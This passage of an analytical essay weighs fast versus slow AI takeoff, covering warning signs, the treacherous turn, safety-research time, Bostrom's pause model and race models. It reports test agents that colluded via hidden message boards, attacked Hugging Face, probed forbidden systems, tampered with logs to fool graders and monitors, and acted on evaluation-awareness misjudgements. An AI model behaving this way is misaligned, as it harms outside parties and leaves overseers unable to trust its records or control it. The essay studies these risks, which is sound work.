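| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | An internal security alert, then contact with the victim |
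| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days | A review of past runs |
| Anthropic's three incidents | April for the earliest | 24 July | At least 12 weeks for the earliest | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |

The incidents clearly support the claim that precursor systems misbehave in ways people can see if they look. They also show that one sign can lead people to others, since Anthropic found its cases within two days of starting to search. There is much weaker evidence that people notice misbehaviour in time. These delays are known only for incidents that somebody eventually found, so they probably understate how long misbehaviour can go unnoticed.

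A delay of weeks matters more when the systems are changing quickly. In Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators compares the attack with the typical publicly known case from six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test so that it would pass. The 73 days between the first attempt on 8 May and the discovery on 20 July are about 40% of that half-year. If AI speeds up AI research during takeoff, capabilities would change much more in the same 73 days. A company could shorten the delay by monitoring its agents better, as OpenAI says it is doing, but the benefit would then come from the monitoring, which could help in a fast takeoff too.

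### Whether weaker systems predict stronger ones

KR warned in 2020 that weaker systems may not reveal much about their successors. Understanding an AI with twice human ability helps only if a vastly superhuman system poses similar dangers, and much of the traditional worry about sudden takeoffs assumes that some of the dangers are different. People also can't observe what a system would do with a chance to seize power until it has one.

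The events at OpenAI offer a small test of prediction, in which agents' behavior in May was a good guide to their behavior in July. The research model behind most of the attack was trained while the first improvised message board existed, and after staff closed the gaps they knew about, its agents found another way to leave messages. OpenAI's later review of one of the model's training runs found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the computing environment became more common as training went on. In some cases the agent earned a reward for doing so, which would have reinforced the habit. Anyone who had studied those records in June would have had good reason to expect more of this behavior.

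People who had seen only the earlier cases of cheating probably would not have expected 700 agents to attack a company together. Cotra, who has studied AI risk for years, lists five things she still had wrong when she began the investigation, after the attack was public. She had assumed that a few agents broke out separately, and that they wanted the answers to their tasks. She had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. The earlier cases correctly suggested that agents would cheat, but gave little idea of the scale or the cooperation. This is roughly the problem KR describes, and it appeared between systems only months apart.

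OpenAI gives reasons not to extrapolate too far in the other direction. It calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that unsolved group. In experiments after the incident, running the models with the instructions and software of OpenAI's ordinary products could reduce their tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These results are preliminary and come from the company itself. The conditions that led to the incident may also not stay unusual, since OpenAI says that broken tasks are hard to avoid in training on this scale.

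Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed they were in a simulation. That interpretation is reasonable for most of the runs, and it is also the more comfortable one for the company. A real warning sign is likely to come with a similar explanation, so people can notice it promptly and still learn the wrong lesson.

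Some catastrophes would happen without any earlier misbehaviour by AI. People who control obedient AI could use it to stage a coup without any fault in the AI. If people lose their influence gradually, each AI system along the way may be about as considerate as a decent person, and things may seem to be going well in the year when somebody could still change course.

### When small steps are safer than one leap

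KR points out that even if every step in capability is small, many small risks can add up to the risk of one large leap. Suppose a takeoff consists of twenty steps, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe if the world has survived the earlier ones. The chance of surviving all twenty is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the total risk is about 18%.

More generally, if each of *n* steps carries a risk *p*, and a single leap over the same distance carries a risk *R*, the steps are safer only if

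1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ < *R*

If the leap had a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, for example, twenty equally risky steps would be safer only if each carried a risk below about 1.8%. Dividing the leap into steps does not by itself lower the total risk, because the same risk may be spread across the steps.

People can gain from small steps by learning between them. In these illustrations, the first step always carries a risk of 1%:

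- People learn from each step, and every step is 20% less risky than the one before. The total risk over twenty steps is just under 5%.
- People learn nothing, and the risk stays at 1%. The total is about 18%.
- People learn something, but the systems become dangerous faster than anyone can keep up, so every step is 10% riskier than the one before. The total is about 44%.

If AI improves in small steps, a dangerous flaw can also show up in an accident that people survive before it causes a catastrophe. An agent that breaks into a company and gets caught has done harm, but people can still shut it down, while a much stronger agent with the same tendencies might be impossible to stop. The early accident helps only if people can recover from it and they change the next system because of it.

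KR doubts that researchers would take that much care. The physicists who worked on the first nuclear weapons checked whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had fears about its collider examined before using it. Both cases involved an obvious moment of danger. When capability builds up gradually, KR expects people to take each step without weighing the risk again. OpenAI's decisions on 27 June and 7 July look like examples of this, because staff dealt with the immediate fault and continued the tests. The company stopped work on the model only after the attack.

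Even in a slow takeoff, outsiders may face a sudden jump in capabilities if companies keep their strongest models to themselves for long periods. The argument for small steps supports continuous progress, but it favours a long takeoff only if people use the extra time to learn between steps.

### The treacherous turn

The most serious objection to relying on warning signs is that an AI might deliberately hide them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to succeed. A system could do this without malice if it had goals that its makers did not intend and understood its position well enough. If people saw those goals, they would retrain the system or shut it down, and it would not achieve them. Good behaviour therefore serves its goals best until people can no longer stop it.

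The result is that good behaviour in a weak system may be very poor evidence. Suppose people think there is a chance *m* that a new system has bad goals. A safe system always passes their test, and a system with bad goals has a chance *s* of slipping up. After the system passes, the chance that it has bad goals is

*m*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*m*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *m*]

Suppose the initial probability *m* that a system is bad is 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration. If bad systems slip up nine times out of ten, passing a test lowers this probability to about 2%. If they slip up half the time, it falls to 11%. If they never slip up, it stays at 20%, even after a thousand tests. For the same reason, surviving ten small steps is less reassuring if a treacherous system would have let people survive all ten.

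The usual reply is that less capable systems would be bad at concealment, so some AIs should try to deceive people and fail before any AI can deceive everyone. People could study those AIs and design against the problem, and a slower takeoff would give them more time to do so. This is a good reply, but it assumes that systems will have a motive to hide things before they become good at it. An AI might already be a skilled writer, negotiator and hacker when it first acquires a reason to deceive its makers, and it could then succeed without first trying and failing.

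The Hugging Face attack partly supports the reply. Agents worked hard to alter the records of their own actions because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. According to OpenAI, the models were highly explicit about their attempts at deception in their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Their deception was clumsy, as the reply predicts, and investigators learned a lot from it.

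But the agents partly succeeded. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had appeared to run one command while running another, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Cotra says that the agents did affect the logs that she and her colleagues were reading. The investigators discovered this only on their second-to-last day, although they were looking for misbehaviour and could read the agents' private reasoning. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and Cotra thinks they could easily have concealed much more if they had been trying to fool people.

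How developers respond to clumsy deception also matters. If they train a model against the behavior they caught, it may become honest, or it may become better at avoiding detection. Both outcomes would look like success, but in the second the model would still be deceptive and developers would have lost the warning sign.

Another weakness of tests is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The usual fear is that it will behave better in tests than in real use. Anthropic's incidents show the opposite mistake, in which models did real damage because they took real systems for part of a test. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and went ahead. The older Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued anyway, while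 the newest of the three models stopped once it recognised this.

Anthropic says this pattern fits the idea that more advanced models behave more appropriately, but warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases. The pattern also fits the less encouraging idea that newer models are better at telling when their actions have real consequences. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in these runs, but they predict very different behaviour from a system that is no longer at risk of being switched off.

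Cotra calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning, and is not sure that people will get another one as clear before it is too late. She expects that within about six months of her August essay, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. This is one researcher's forecast, and it covers only what agents could do. But if concealment does improve that quickly, most of the years added by a longer takeoff would come after the systems had learned to hide, so the extra time would give less warning than one might expect.

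## How much safety research each speed allows

Extra time during takeoff could help even if it brought no warning signs, because researchers could use it to make AI safer. Research time is the only item that all eight lists in the table above count in favour of a slow takeoff. But authors use it to mean three different things:

- Researchers have more months or years to work in.
- More people work on the problem.
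- Each piece of work is worth more, because researchers can study the systems they are worried about instead of guessing what those systems will be like.

The length of a takeoff doesn't determine how many people work on safety during it. A frightened government could hire ten thousand researchers during a six-month takeoff, and a ten-year takeoff could pass with hardly anyone joining the field. How much more time or more researchers would help depends on what kind of problem AI safety turns out to be.

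### What 600 times as much work would buy

Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that better-aimed work could be "several times more valuable", and that there could be "perhaps hundreds of times" as much of it if public support matched that for work on climate change. If we take "several" as 3 and "hundreds" as 200, purely for illustration, a slow takeoff would bring 600 times as much effective work.

That is a little over nine doublings. Research tends to get harder as people use up the easy results, so a simple assumption is that each doubling of the work adds the same amount to the chance of success. If each doubling adds 4 percentage points, the extra work adds about 37 points, 31 from the quantity and 6 from the better aim. The total does not depend much on the exact guesses. If public concern produced 100 times as much work instead of 200, the total would fall by only 4 points.

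The same assumption supports Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice to aim today's research at fast takeoffs, because it implies that one extra project would matter 600 times as much in a fast takeoff as in a slow one. Even someone who gave a fast takeoff only a 5% chance would expect about thirty times as much benefit from preparing for it as from preparing for a slow one.

But doing "hundreds of times" as much safety research as has been done so far would be hard in a short takeoff. If the amount of work had always grown by 28% a year, the 2023 estimate of growth in the number of researchers, everything done so far would equal about four years of work at the current pace, and 200 times as much would take about 800 years. Fitting that into a ten-year takeoff would require an average workforce about 80 times the current one. A three-year takeoff would require about 270 times the current workforce,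 and a six-month takeoff about 1,600 times. The three-year takeoff counts as slow under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, but the field would have to grow 270-fold almost at once, with very few experienced people to train the newcomers.

### Work that extra people cannot shorten

Some research is serial. Each step needs the result of the one before, so adding people does little to speed it up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accepted that serial work has some advantages over parallel work, but expected the quantity of extra work to outweigh them. They added that a slower takeoff also leaves more time for serial work.

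Whether the quantity of research matters more than how well it is aimed depends on how much of the work is serial. Suppose today's researchers would need ten years to make advanced AI safe. Six of those years are work that people can share out, and the other four are steps they must take in order. Better-aimed work shortens both parts, because researchers waste less time on approaches that don't apply to the real systems.

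| What changes | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years |
| 200 times as many people | 4.0 years |
| Work worth 3 times as much | 3.3 years |
| Both | 1.3 years |

In this example, making the work three times as valuable helps more than having 200 times as many people. Under the earlier assumption, the extra people accounted for about five-sixths of the benefit. A three-year takeoff is long enough only with both changes, and a six-month takeoff is too short even then.

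Nobody knows how much safety research is serial, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before it. If much of it is, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice to focus on fast takeoffs becomes weaker. Even many new researchers could not quickly make up for missing foundational work, so doing that work early would also be valuable before a slow takeoff.

### Whether time before takeoff is worth less

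The 2023 case for an early, slow takeoff values a month during takeoff above a month before it because researchers could then experiment on very powerful systems, and most of the useful safety work might happen at that stage. How much more a month has to be worth depends on the terms of the trade. If starting early cost two months of preparation for every month it added to takeoff, a month during takeoff would have to be worth more than twice as much. (Whether starting early lengthens takeoff at all depends largely on hardware overhang.)

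The writer who wanted to slow AI progress in 2023 said that some safety work, such as transparency research, does not need powerful systems. Transparency research tries to work out what happens inside a model, and researchers were still doing much of it on tiny models, some of which could run on a laptop. Experiments on deception were already possible with models at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The writer also observed that the work people can do in advance is typically the work that needs the most serial time, because its steps have to happen one after another. If so, the months before takeoff are valuable for research that adding more people later could not speed up.

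The 2026 incidents partly support both sides. Investigators who studied the Hugging Face attack learned how hundreds of agents cooperate, which nobody could have learned from a model on a laptop. But the systems they studied existed before takeoff.

More capable systems can also bring more people into safety research. The same writer suspected that GPT-3 had made funders more willing to pay for this research, because it gave researchers something to experiment on. Organisers at Harvard and MIT found that they recruited students much more effectively with interesting technical problems than with appeals to do good. The field may therefore grow and direct its work better partly for the same reason, and someone who treats these as independent benefits of a slow takeoff may overestimate their combined effect.

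Neither side of this dispute gives a reason to prefer a fast takeoff. But if researchers can do most of the safety research before takeoff begins, the speed of takeoff matters less, and the argument about research time deserves less weight on the lists than its popularity suggests.

### Using each generation of AI to align the next

Some of the extra workers could be AI systems. Developers would use each generation to help align the next. For example, GPT-5 would help align GPT-6.

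Supporters argue that building an AI that helps with alignment is much easier than solving alignment directly. They also think judging alignment research is easier than doing it, and that a fairly narrow system could do this research. Today's language models can already help a little without being able to cause a catastrophe. If progress is continuous, they should be able to help build a slightly better assistant that is also safe, which could then help build the next.

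This plan needs continuity as well as time. Suppose an assistant can reliably check a system up to twice as capable as itself, and capability increases about a thousandfold during takeoff. Developers then need ten handovers from one generation to the next. If each handover takes three months of testing, all ten take two and a half years. A six-month takeoff would leave about 18 days for each handover.

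A ten-year takeoff allows plenty of time for ten handovers, but it could still include a sudden jump in capability. If a new training method produced a system eight times as capable as the best assistant, that assistant could not check it. The years before the jump would not help, because nobody would have built the generations in between. Developers could build them afterward, but they would have to leave the stronger system unused in the meantime.

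Even without a jump, small errors can add up over ten handovers, just as small risks add up over many steps in capability. A misaligned assistant could also deliberately approve a successor that shares its goals, a danger Ord described in 2026. Human reviewers might catch this, but it would get harder as the research became more difficult to follow.

The claim that judging research is easier than doing it holds better for some kinds of research than others. If an AI assistant proposes a way to make a model refuse dangerous requests, people can test it the same afternoon, but they have no safe way to test an argument that a system will stay honest once nobody can switch it off.

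AI would also speed up the research that makes AI more capable. If it made capability research and safety research both ten times as fast, takeoff would take a tenth of the time but include just as much safety research between one generation and the next. The faster takeoff would lose only the work that AI could not speed up, such as experiments that take months and decisions people have to make themselves, though that could still be the most important part. Capability research may also be easier to automate, since it is easier to measure. Safety research would then fall behind unless developers gave it a larger share of their computing power.

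For AI-assisted research, then, the amount of safety work done for each increase in capability is a better measure than the length of takeoff, which is a poor guide to how much work gets done. A careful company in a two-year takeoff could do more safety work for each increase in capability than a careless one in a five-year takeoff.

### Bostrom's case for a short pause

Most lists don't count any harm from taking extra time for research. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts the deaths that occur during the delay, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it, roughly what they could expect if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. On those figures, launching superintelligence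 immediately raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

Waiting is worthwhile if safety research lowers that chance quickly enough. If the risk starts at *p* and falls at a continuous rate *r*, the best time to launch is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If this gives a negative number, the best time is now.

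Roughly, the world should wait until another year of research would save fewer people than would die during that year. Suppose the risk is 20% and research reduces it by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so about 2% of people die because of the wait. The best delay is therefore eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is more than nine years.

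Bostrom then drops the assumption that research makes steady progress. Researchers have to work with precursor systems until AGI exists, but then they can study AGI itself, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with research. He expects this to produce a "safety windfall", a burst of quick progress that slows as researchers solve the easier problems. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI arrives and 25% a year for the next year. It then falls by 5 or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that.

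One of his scenarios has AGI arriving in five years, with the risk falling by 5% a year until then and again after the windfall. Starting from 50%, the risk develops like this:

| If launch happens | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|
| Now, if AGI already existed | 50% |
| When AGI arrives | 39% |
| 0.3 years later | 27% |
| 1.3 years later | 20% |
| 6.3 years later | 16% |

The best pause is 1.3 years, just long enough to collect the windfall. Pausing another five years would lower the risk by less than 5 percentage points, while about 12% of people would die waiting. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, they would do best to get it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This would be best even though the risk at launch would be 26% instead of 20%.

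The pause would begin when AI has reached roughly human level, which falls within takeoff as Cotton-Barratt and Ord define it. Bostrom's argument therefore supports lengthening takeoff by months or a few years, at the stage when research is most productive, but not making it last for decades.

The pause is short because Bostrom assumes that safety progress slows so soon. If AGI is already available and the risk instead falls by a steady 10% every year from the same starting level, the best delay in an otherwise similar version of his model is 8.4 years. The windfall is plausible, but its size and duration are guesses, and Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

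The basic version also assumes that people can study AGI without disaster. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, so the period of study can be dangerous too. In another version, Bostrom represents a more dangerous world by doubling the ordinary death rate once AGI exists. In the scenario above, but with a starting risk of 20%, this shortens the best pause from about nine months to less than four.

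Safety tests can justify a longer pause. In another version, people don't know how dangerous their AGI is, but riskier systems are more likely to fail tests. In the scenario where AGI is five years away, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from about 20% to 17%. These tests would be less useful if dangerous systems could pass them by hiding their goals.

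### What changes if future people count

Bostrom's calculations cover only people who are alive now. He says this openly, and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. A reader who recreated his basic model in the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* showed how much depends on this choice. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live after them. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. They could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the chance of extinction at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. (The same reader found that one of Bostrom's tables lists a delay of 14.3 years where his formula gives about 31.)

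Olle Häggström, a mathematician who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his views about AI, was appalled by Bostrom's paper. His *Full speed ahead!* objects that the paper counts people's well-being but mostly ignores their preferences, including the wish that humanity should continue. It also points out that the paper never mentions consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence. In his view, Bostrom's statement that he is only exploring one ethical perspective is a "deniability clause", because Bostrom chose to publish this analysis first and may never finish one from a different perspective.

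Bostrom had already answered similar criticism in the comments from Jan Kulveit, who wrote that ordinary people want things the calculation leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world they can understand. Kulveit expected people to quote the paper as vague support for speeding up AI. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. He said he would not endorse the paper's ethical perspective as the whole truth, but thought it could be part of a more complicated view and was worth working out separately. He added that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch.

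Another critic argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might exist in the distant future. That is true, but the critic pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

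Häggström is right that Bostrom's disclaimer does not settle the matter, because someone who reads only the abstract could easily mistake the paper for general advice. But Häggström's criticism does not affect the idea of a safety windfall. If researchers learn fastest once they have the real system, pausing at that point is valuable whether or not we consider future generations, and considering them is a reason to pause longer.

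The lists of dangers compare only the chances of catastrophe, while Bostrom also counts the people who die of other causes while the world waits. In his basic model, the risk at launch keeps falling for as long as people delay. He prefers a short pause because of the deaths during the wait, so his preference is not evidence that a longer takeoff would be more dangerous.

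## What the number of competitors does to the risk

Of the five recurring items, only the number of competitors appears on any list in the table as a point in favour of a fast takeoff. Authors on both sides agree that a slower takeoff gives rivals time to catch up, so several developers would have very powerful AI at about the same time. They disagree about whether that is reassuring or alarming.

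In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave reasons why having more competitors could reduce the risk. Companies that built AGI commercially would probably license copies for many uses, and competitors would have time to develop comparable systems. In the short term, this would keep the balance of power closer to today's and leave more time for safety work. A world with many different systems also depends less on any one of them, so a treacherous turn or a hidden flaw in one would do less damage.

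People who think a slow takeoff is more dangerous also expect it to produce many competing developers. They argue that close rivals give each developer a reason to spend less on safety, and that more projects mean more chances for one to go wrong. Several states with comparable AI may also go to war with each other, while a single dominant state would have no equal to fight.

### Whether one bad system is enough

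The danger that extra developers add depends on what one AI system can do to the others. Suppose five projects each build a powerful AI, and each has an independent 10% chance of going badly wrong. If a single bad AI can ruin everything, the chance of disaster is 41%, compared with 10% for one project. If a single good AI can protect everyone from the bad ones, disaster happens only if all five fail, a chance of one in 100,000. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument about single failures works only if the good systems can contain the bad one.

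These failures may not be independent. Developers hire each other's staff and train their systems in similar ways, so the systems could share a flaw. If the systems always fail together, five projects are as risky as one.

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein defend a multipolar world using much more pessimistic numbers. In a draft called *The Polarity Problem*, they suppose that each new AGI has only a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth will almost certainly be on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would do better with this minority of advocates, and compare humanity's position to that of a small state in a coalition.

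The comparison with small states is the weakest part of the argument. Small states have influence partly because larger ones want their votes, bases or trade, and it is unclear what people could offer a superintelligence. The hostile nine-tenths might also agree to divide the world among themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their preference tentative and accept that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of long wars between AIs. They do not recommend more AGI projects, because more projects would make it harder for people to agree not to build such systems, or to find and disable the dangerous ones.

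### How a race lowers safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small model of the pressure to cut corners, which later work on AI races often cites. It works like this:

- There are *n* teams. Chance gives each one a capability between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
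- The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race and builds the first AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works.

The last number, *e*, measures enmity. It is 0 when a team does not care who wins and 1 when the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

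In the simplest version, teams know nobody's capability, including their own. They all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

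*s* = *µ* ÷ (*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams take full precautions. Otherwise, doubling either the number of teams or the enmity between them halves the safety level. More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI riskier.

If teams know their own capability but not anyone else's, strong teams are more careful than weak ones. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Any more caution would make it worthwhile for the runner-up to cut its own safety and overtake. The formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

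| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk in this model. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information does too. The risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. But if enmity is low and skill matters little, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own.

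Extra teams can also lower the risk. If *µ* is 6, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first out of five than out of two.

The model does not include time, so it does not compare fast and slow takeoffs directly. A slow takeoff would probably mean more teams. Those teams would probably also know more about each other's progress, because companies would release products for years. Both changes generally make the race more dangerous. If a fast takeoff leaves one team far ahead, that team has room to be careful. With enmity at 1 and everyone's capability known, a team with a lead of 0.1 adopts a tenth of full safety, and a team with a lead of 0.8 adopts four-fifths.

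In the model, only the first AI can cause a disaster. This leaves out at least one danger of having many teams, which is that a careless runner-up could cause a disaster a month later. The model also treats enmity between teams as fixed, although rivals might come to trust each other during a long takeoff, especially if governments helped them coordinate.

### Whether people race this way

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a racing game. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

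The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful if the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. In further exploratory analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to make players less careful, but the evidence was weaker. In the fullest analyses, race position after both players had chosen safely had a statistically significant effect only if the researchers also accounted for players' first choices.

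The experiment supports the idea that rivals copy each other's recklessness. Every race had two players, so it cannot show the effect of adding a third or fifth competitor. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm people who had no part in the race.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which companies share the risk of a catastrophe and the number of companies can vary. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Spending more makes it faster and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any company destroys all of them. A company therefore gets the whole benefit of its own speed but considers only its share of the danger.

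Gan expresses the result as the reduction in danger that a company would demand before accepting another month of delay. With *N* companies, this is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three companies and Gan's main assumptions, a month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083 before a racing company accepts it. If a common rule bound all three, 0.0025 would be enough, about a thirty-third as much.

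| Companies | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to them, so only the differences between the rows are informative, and those depend on the fit. For this table, Gan also assumed that adding a company adds no danger if every company keeps the same pace. When Gan instead assumed that each company's research adds a fixed amount of danger, extra companies did not always make the others race harder, but total risk still rose with each company added, from one to five.

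In this model, the number of competitors affects how long takeoff lasts. The lists instead share the premise that a long takeoff produces many competitors. Both could be true, since a slow takeoff might attract rivals who then speed it up.

If every company had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the risk with three companies would fall only from 75% to about 54%, because they would respond by racing harder. Gan also finds that companies would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability research immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues, whose teams learn how strong their rivals are but don't get their rivals' discoveries. However, Gan counts only the danger of losing control of AI, and published discoveries would also reach people who want to misuse them.

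Racing to build AGI may be a mistake even for the countries that do it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. They object that the benefits of winning may be smaller than supporters believe, and that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race too. If they are right, competition does not force anyone to cut safety, but governments may do so anyway because they fear being second. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It also predicts that a race would encourage secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

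Fighting harms both sides, so rivals could in principle avoid war by bargaining. The political scientist James Fearon explains that bargaining fails because each side may hide or exaggerate its strength, and neither may trust the other to keep an agreement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply this explanation to competing AGIs and expect both problems, because a leader that wins concessions today can still gain by attacking later. States would face similar problems if AI changed their relative strength every few months, and a longer takeoff would allow more time in which such a war could start.

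### Whether a slow takeoff keeps rivals close

All of these arguments depend on rivals being able to catch up during a slow takeoff. But Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 post that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in what he called a soft takeoff, roughly an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a technological lead of 30 years was probably enough for world domination during the Industrial Revolution. At 10 times that speed, a lead of 3 years should be enough, and at 100 times, about 4 months. He thought leads of that length were reasonably common and that a company could keep one by hoarding its discoveries.

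Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused two measures of a project's lead, the number of ideas it has kept secret and the time its rivals need to catch up. If a company is twelve months of work ahead and progress available to everyone then speeds up tenfold, its rivals can do that work in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the company would need ten times as many secret ideas.

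The correction removes the advantage Kokotajlo had expected from a faster pace. Before the speed-up, the leader needs 30 years, and its one-year lead is a thirtieth of that. Afterwards, the leader needs only 3 years, but its lead has shrunk to a tenth of a year, which is still a thirtieth. His original argument kept the lead at one year, so it seemed to have grown to a third of the time needed.

How much a lead shrinks depends on where the progress comes from. Kokotajlo compares two projects that rely entirely on their own discoveries to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

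Kokotajlo thought a single company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He thought a company might also use AI-assisted lobbying and activism to take over the US government. A commenter said that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research does, which would make research easier to hoard. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but did not know whether it would matter enough.

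### When the leader can stop everyone else

Even a five-week lead could be enough if the leader can disable its rivals within that time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model has one AGI that attacks and another that tries to defend itself. Let *A* be the time needed to prepare an attack, *D* the time needed to prepare a defence, and *L* the time by which the second AGI starts later. Both need the same time *T* to complete takeoff, which in this model ends once an AGI is free to act and able to plan an attack or a defence. The attack is ready at *T* + *A* and the defence at *L* + *T* + *D*. One winner emerges if the attack comes first:

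*A* < *L* + *D*

The length of takeoff cancels out, so the result is the same whether takeoff lasts a month or ten years. If an attack takes 10 days to prepare, a defence takes 5 days and the second AGI starts 36 days after the leader, the leader wins because its attack is ready 31 days before the other's defence. For both to survive, an attack would have to take more than 41 days to prepare.

These times can also vary randomly. With average times of 60 for the lag, 6 for an attack and 3 for a defence, a single winner is almost certain. If the lag averages 15 and an attack takes 30, the chance of a single winner drops to about 0.3%. The outcome depends on the size of the lead compared with the time an attack takes, and nobody knows how long an attack would take.

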